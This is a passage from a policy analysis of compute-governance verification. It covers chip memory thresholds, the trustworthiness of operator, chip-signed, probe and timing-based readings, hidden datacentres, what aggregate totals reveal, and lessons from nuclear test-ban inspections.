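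The proposed registration threshold is based only on computing speed, so Rahman would add a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an unregistered 10^25 model by about half and require about five times as many nodes for the same quality. He expects little trouble for small users, because workstations and standard eight-GPU servers would stay below the limit.

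That is true of servers with H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory, but not of newer ones. By his own figures for NVIDIA's GB200 rack, eight GPUs of that generation have about 1,540 gigabytes and are as fast as 18 H100s, so one server would exceed both limits. A university department or start-up that bought a single machine would have to register it. Registration may cost little, but the number of people affected would grow with every generation of chips. Raising the limits would spare them, but it would also let each unregistered node hold a larger model.

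## Whether the readings can be trusted, and what totals disclose

Governments have repeatedly asked technology companies to give investigators a way to read encrypted messages, an arrangement called exceptional access. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) summarizes the technical case against it, which is that if a system lets one outsider in, somebody less trustworthy may get in the same way. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that exceptional access also makes systems more complex, which leaves more room for mistakes, and that whoever stores the keys becomes a target for attackers.

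In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, worries about privacy and weaknesses in the technology prevented its wide adoption. They support using hardware to oversee AI, but they expect the public to be just as sceptical of anything resembling the Clipper chip.

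A meter that reports only totals avoids much of the objection. It can count the bytes on a link even when the data is encrypted, so it needs no decryption key, and a thief who steals its records gets no weights, code or training data. Baker and colleagues note that a device that analyses the data itself works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. If the meter also has no power to stop a chip, neither a hacker nor a hostile government can use it to shut down a datacentre.

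But the meter still needs a channel for its reports, and a flaw in that channel could let an attacker into the machine or leak data. Baker and colleagues suggest physically limiting how much data a monitoring device can send, and keeping it off the internet. Authorities may also expand a meter's use once datacentres have installed it, for example by demanding a reading every second instead of every month, or by issuing a software update that lets them stop chips. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips reject any update that several countries haven't approved. They also warn that an agency with access to every company's readings would attract attackers, even if it never misused the data itself.

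NVIDIA opposes building controls into its chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), by its chief security officer, cites the Clipper chip in arguing that GPUs should have neither backdoors nor kill switches, but accepts optional software that the user controls. A compulsory meter falls between a kill switch and optional software, because it can't stop the chip and the owner can't turn it off.

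### Readings from the operator's own software

In laboratory tests, classifiers that used chip counters were accurate on genuine readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads those counters, so an operator could make up readings, or replay readings from permitted work while running something else. A better classifier can't solve this problem, because replayed readings match those of permitted work. The published detection rates therefore apply only if the verifier can protect the counters, the transmission of the readings and the software that processes them.

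Current chips offer little protection against tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that whoever administers the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

Software readings are still useful when the operator wants them to be right. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for large fleets of GPUs. An open-source program on each machine sends readings such as power draw and utilisation to an NVIDIA-hosted portal, and it can't change how the GPUs run. NVIDIA presents it as a maintenance tool. The design resembles the reporting half of a compute meter, but a regulator couldn't rely on it against an unwilling operator, who could choose not to install it.

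### Readings signed by the chip

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip's readings could be authenticated. Each chip holds a private key that its owner can't extract. A protected part of the chip records a measure of activity, such as clock cycles, and signs it with the key. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, which shows that the reading came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. If each report also carries a number that only goes up, the operator can't resubmit an old one.

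A chip will sign a false number if someone has tampered with its meter, so a valid signature doesn't show that the reading is correct. Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but here the owner may want to cheat and has physical access to the chip. The verifier also needs to know that no chips are missing from the report. An operator could send accurate signed readings from 900 chips and omit another 100. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues pair signed readings with a way to verify which chips belong to a cluster.

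Some of the parts exist. NVIDIA and other manufacturers sell chips with confidential computing, a feature that hides a program and its data from whoever runs the machine and can sign the program's results. Its security record is mixed. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related features, according to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues. Monfared and colleagues cite a cheap, practical attack on NVIDIA's version and note that NVIDIA does not intend the feature to withstand advanced physical attacks.

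No complete meter for governance exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no working prototype, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take 4 more years to spread widely. It considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest option, but the weakest against an operator who cheats. Replacing chips already in use would be expensive, as Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million new H100s at $120 billion.

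### The verifier's own instruments

A verifier who owns the instrument doesn't have to trust the chip. The laboratory tests took this approach, using electrical current probes to identify most training on a single H200. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that using such probes in practice would require physical access to the hardware, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site.

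The number of sensors could also be a problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the margin of error small might require one for every chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. The operator also has reason to worry, since a sensor could conceal equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the sensors to check that they match it.

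A network device can count the traffic passing through an ordinary cable, but the fastest links between chips often run through proprietary hardware or through parts packaged with the chip itself. Baker and colleagues conclude that manufacturers would have to redesign or modify that hardware before anyone could tap all of the traffic.

Even perfectly accurate readings can lead to a wrong conclusion if the reference recordings include training. In Kimpson's tests, 90 seconds of training in half an hour of reference recordings completely hid one disguised run.

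### Timing a machine that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted counters, chips or probes. Their verifier sends a GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long the GPU took. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

Three of their puzzles load different parts of the chip. One searches for a number that meets a mathematical condition, which takes many parallel attempts and a lot of memory. Another is a chain of calculations where each step depends on the previous result, so extra cores can't shorten it. The third multiplies large matrices, which occupies the tensor cores. In tests on an older T4 GPU and an H100, answers took longer when the GPU was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

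The fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that draws on data scattered throughout. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link, which adds roughly

delay ≈ amount of data ÷ speed of the link.

With 60 gigabytes of test data on an H100, moving the data to the host computer's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. Running a model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the test data out and also caused a visible delay.

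The first three puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down the operator's own work. The memory test has little effect on power or speed, but it takes up 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, the remaining 20 gigabytes would hold a training job of only about 1.25 billion weights per chip. The test is therefore better suited to a chip that is supposed to be idle than to one in normal use.

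None of the four tests can distinguish training from inference. The experiments used language models that were answering prompts, and a late answer shows only that something else was using the chip. Monfared and colleagues don't give detection or false-alarm rates, and they say the tests aren't cryptographic proof. They also explored a way to identify which model of GPU is answering, but it can't tell two GPUs of the same model apart.

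| Source of the reading | What it requires | Does it exist? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's software | An honest operator | Yes | The operator can forge or replay readings |
| Signed readings from the chip | A secure meter and key in every chip | Only some of the parts | The owner may tamper with the meter or leave chips out |
| Verifier's current probe | Access to the hardware, probably staff on site | Tested on one H200 | Needs many devices and sound reference recordings |
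| Verifier's network device | Access to every important link | Prototypes on ordinary networks | Can't reach all links between chips |
| Timed puzzles | An operator who lets the GPU answer, and some of its time or memory | Tested on two GPU models | Shows activity but not its purpose |

### Chips that no meter covers

In all five sources, the verifier needs to know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that the operator has described its declared work truthfully, checking that this work follows the rules, looking for undeclared work in known datacentres, and looking for undeclared datacentres. Totals help mainly with the search for undeclared work in known datacentres, because they show how much computing the declared jobs have to account for. Baker and colleagues consider classifying work as training or inference a useful supplement, but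 too coarse to complete any of the four tasks.

Each of the six layers is meant to cover all four tasks by itself, so each needs its own way to deal with hidden chips.

| Layer | How it checks known datacentres | How it deals with hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | Chips refuse to run forbidden work |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data between chips and compare it with declarations | Inspectors trace chips from factory to destruction |
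| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples of declared work | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff report hidden sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Inspectors question staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations | Agencies look for hidden sites |

(The methods for hidden chips in the second and third rows are interchangeable.)

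Finding hidden chips may matter more than improving the meters. Baker and colleagues observe that someone planning a violation will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose meters would detect 95 per cent of forbidden runs in known datacentres, but inspectors would find only 30 per cent of hidden ones. A violator who can do either will hide the chips, so the system's overall detection rate will be about 30 per cent even if the meters improve.

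Chips that block forbidden work would make a hidden datacentre less useful, but they would also give somebody the power to stop them, which is much of the objection that a plain meter avoids. Keeping track of chips doesn't create that power. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample throughout the chips' lives, though they would have to find the chips sold before tracking began. Satellite images can help locate large sites, but they are less useful for finding underground or underwater sites, or a training run split among many small sites.

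People are harder to hide in such cases. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, not including the people who build and maintain datacentres. Any of these people might reveal a secret project. But a state could limit the project to a small, closely watched group, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

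### What a company gives away

Totals are less revealing than code or weights, but companies still have commercial reasons to keep them secret. A sudden, sustained rise in operations and traffic shows when a large run began, and the sum shows how big it was. A rival could use this to estimate when the next model will appear. Comparing the operation count with the inventory also shows spare capacity. A customer who knew that a cloud company's chips averaged 10 per cent of their peak would be in a stronger position to negotiate a price.

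Two totals together can reveal more than either does alone. Take a model with P weights that trains on D tokens over S updates, with a full copy on each node and 2 bytes per gradient. The whole cluster performs about 6 × P × D operations. Each node sends and receives 2 × P bytes at every update, or 4 × P × S bytes in all. Dividing one total by the other gives

operations ÷ traffic per node = 1.5 × D ÷ S.

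Dividing total operations by the bytes for each node cancels out the model's size and leaves the number of tokens per update, which is a training setting. If the meters show 6 × 10^24 operations and 10^18 bytes for each node, the developer used about 4 million tokens per update. An outsider who can also count the updates can calculate the model's size. With 2.5 million updates, the size is 10^18 ÷ (4 × 2.5 million), or 100 billion weights. The calculation works only for ordinary training with a dense model, and a monthly total doesn't show the number of updates. Readings frequent enough to show the rhythm of training might show it, and the most successful classifiers depended on that rhythm.

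An essay in War on the Rocks extends the concern to states. A series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, they might indicate how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Stored readings also reveal more as methods of analysis improve, so an operator can't know in advance how much it is disclosing.

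The verifier could collect less data if each device kept its own running total and reported only whether 90 days of operations had passed a threshold. This would conceal most of the timing and the spare capacity, but everyone would have to trust the device's calculation, and inspectors would have no earlier readings to check if they doubted a result.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so doubtful cases might require an on-site inspection, which was also an opportunity to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical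 calculations. The negotiators never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't prohibit underground tests.

An inspection quota would also limit compute monitoring. At the simulated facility detector's rate, 100 datacentres would produce about 55 false alarms a year. If the quota were three or seven visits a year, inspectors would have to resolve nearly all of these alarms by questioning the operator or requesting more data, and each answer would disclose a little more information.

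The essay considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but don't limit them. Such an agreement depends on both countries valuing early warning. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival that warning. The physical evidence is also mixed. A cluster of AI chips is a conspicuous industrial site, and in that respect it resembles a missile silo, which is large, fixed and easy to recognise. But it can do commercial, scientific and military work, just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

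Under the essay's proposed standard, "filterability", a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Reporting only totals is a simple way to attempt this, but the calculation of tokens per update shows that totals can still reveal other information. By the essay's own assessment, it remains conjecture whether any system could meet the standard against a determined state.
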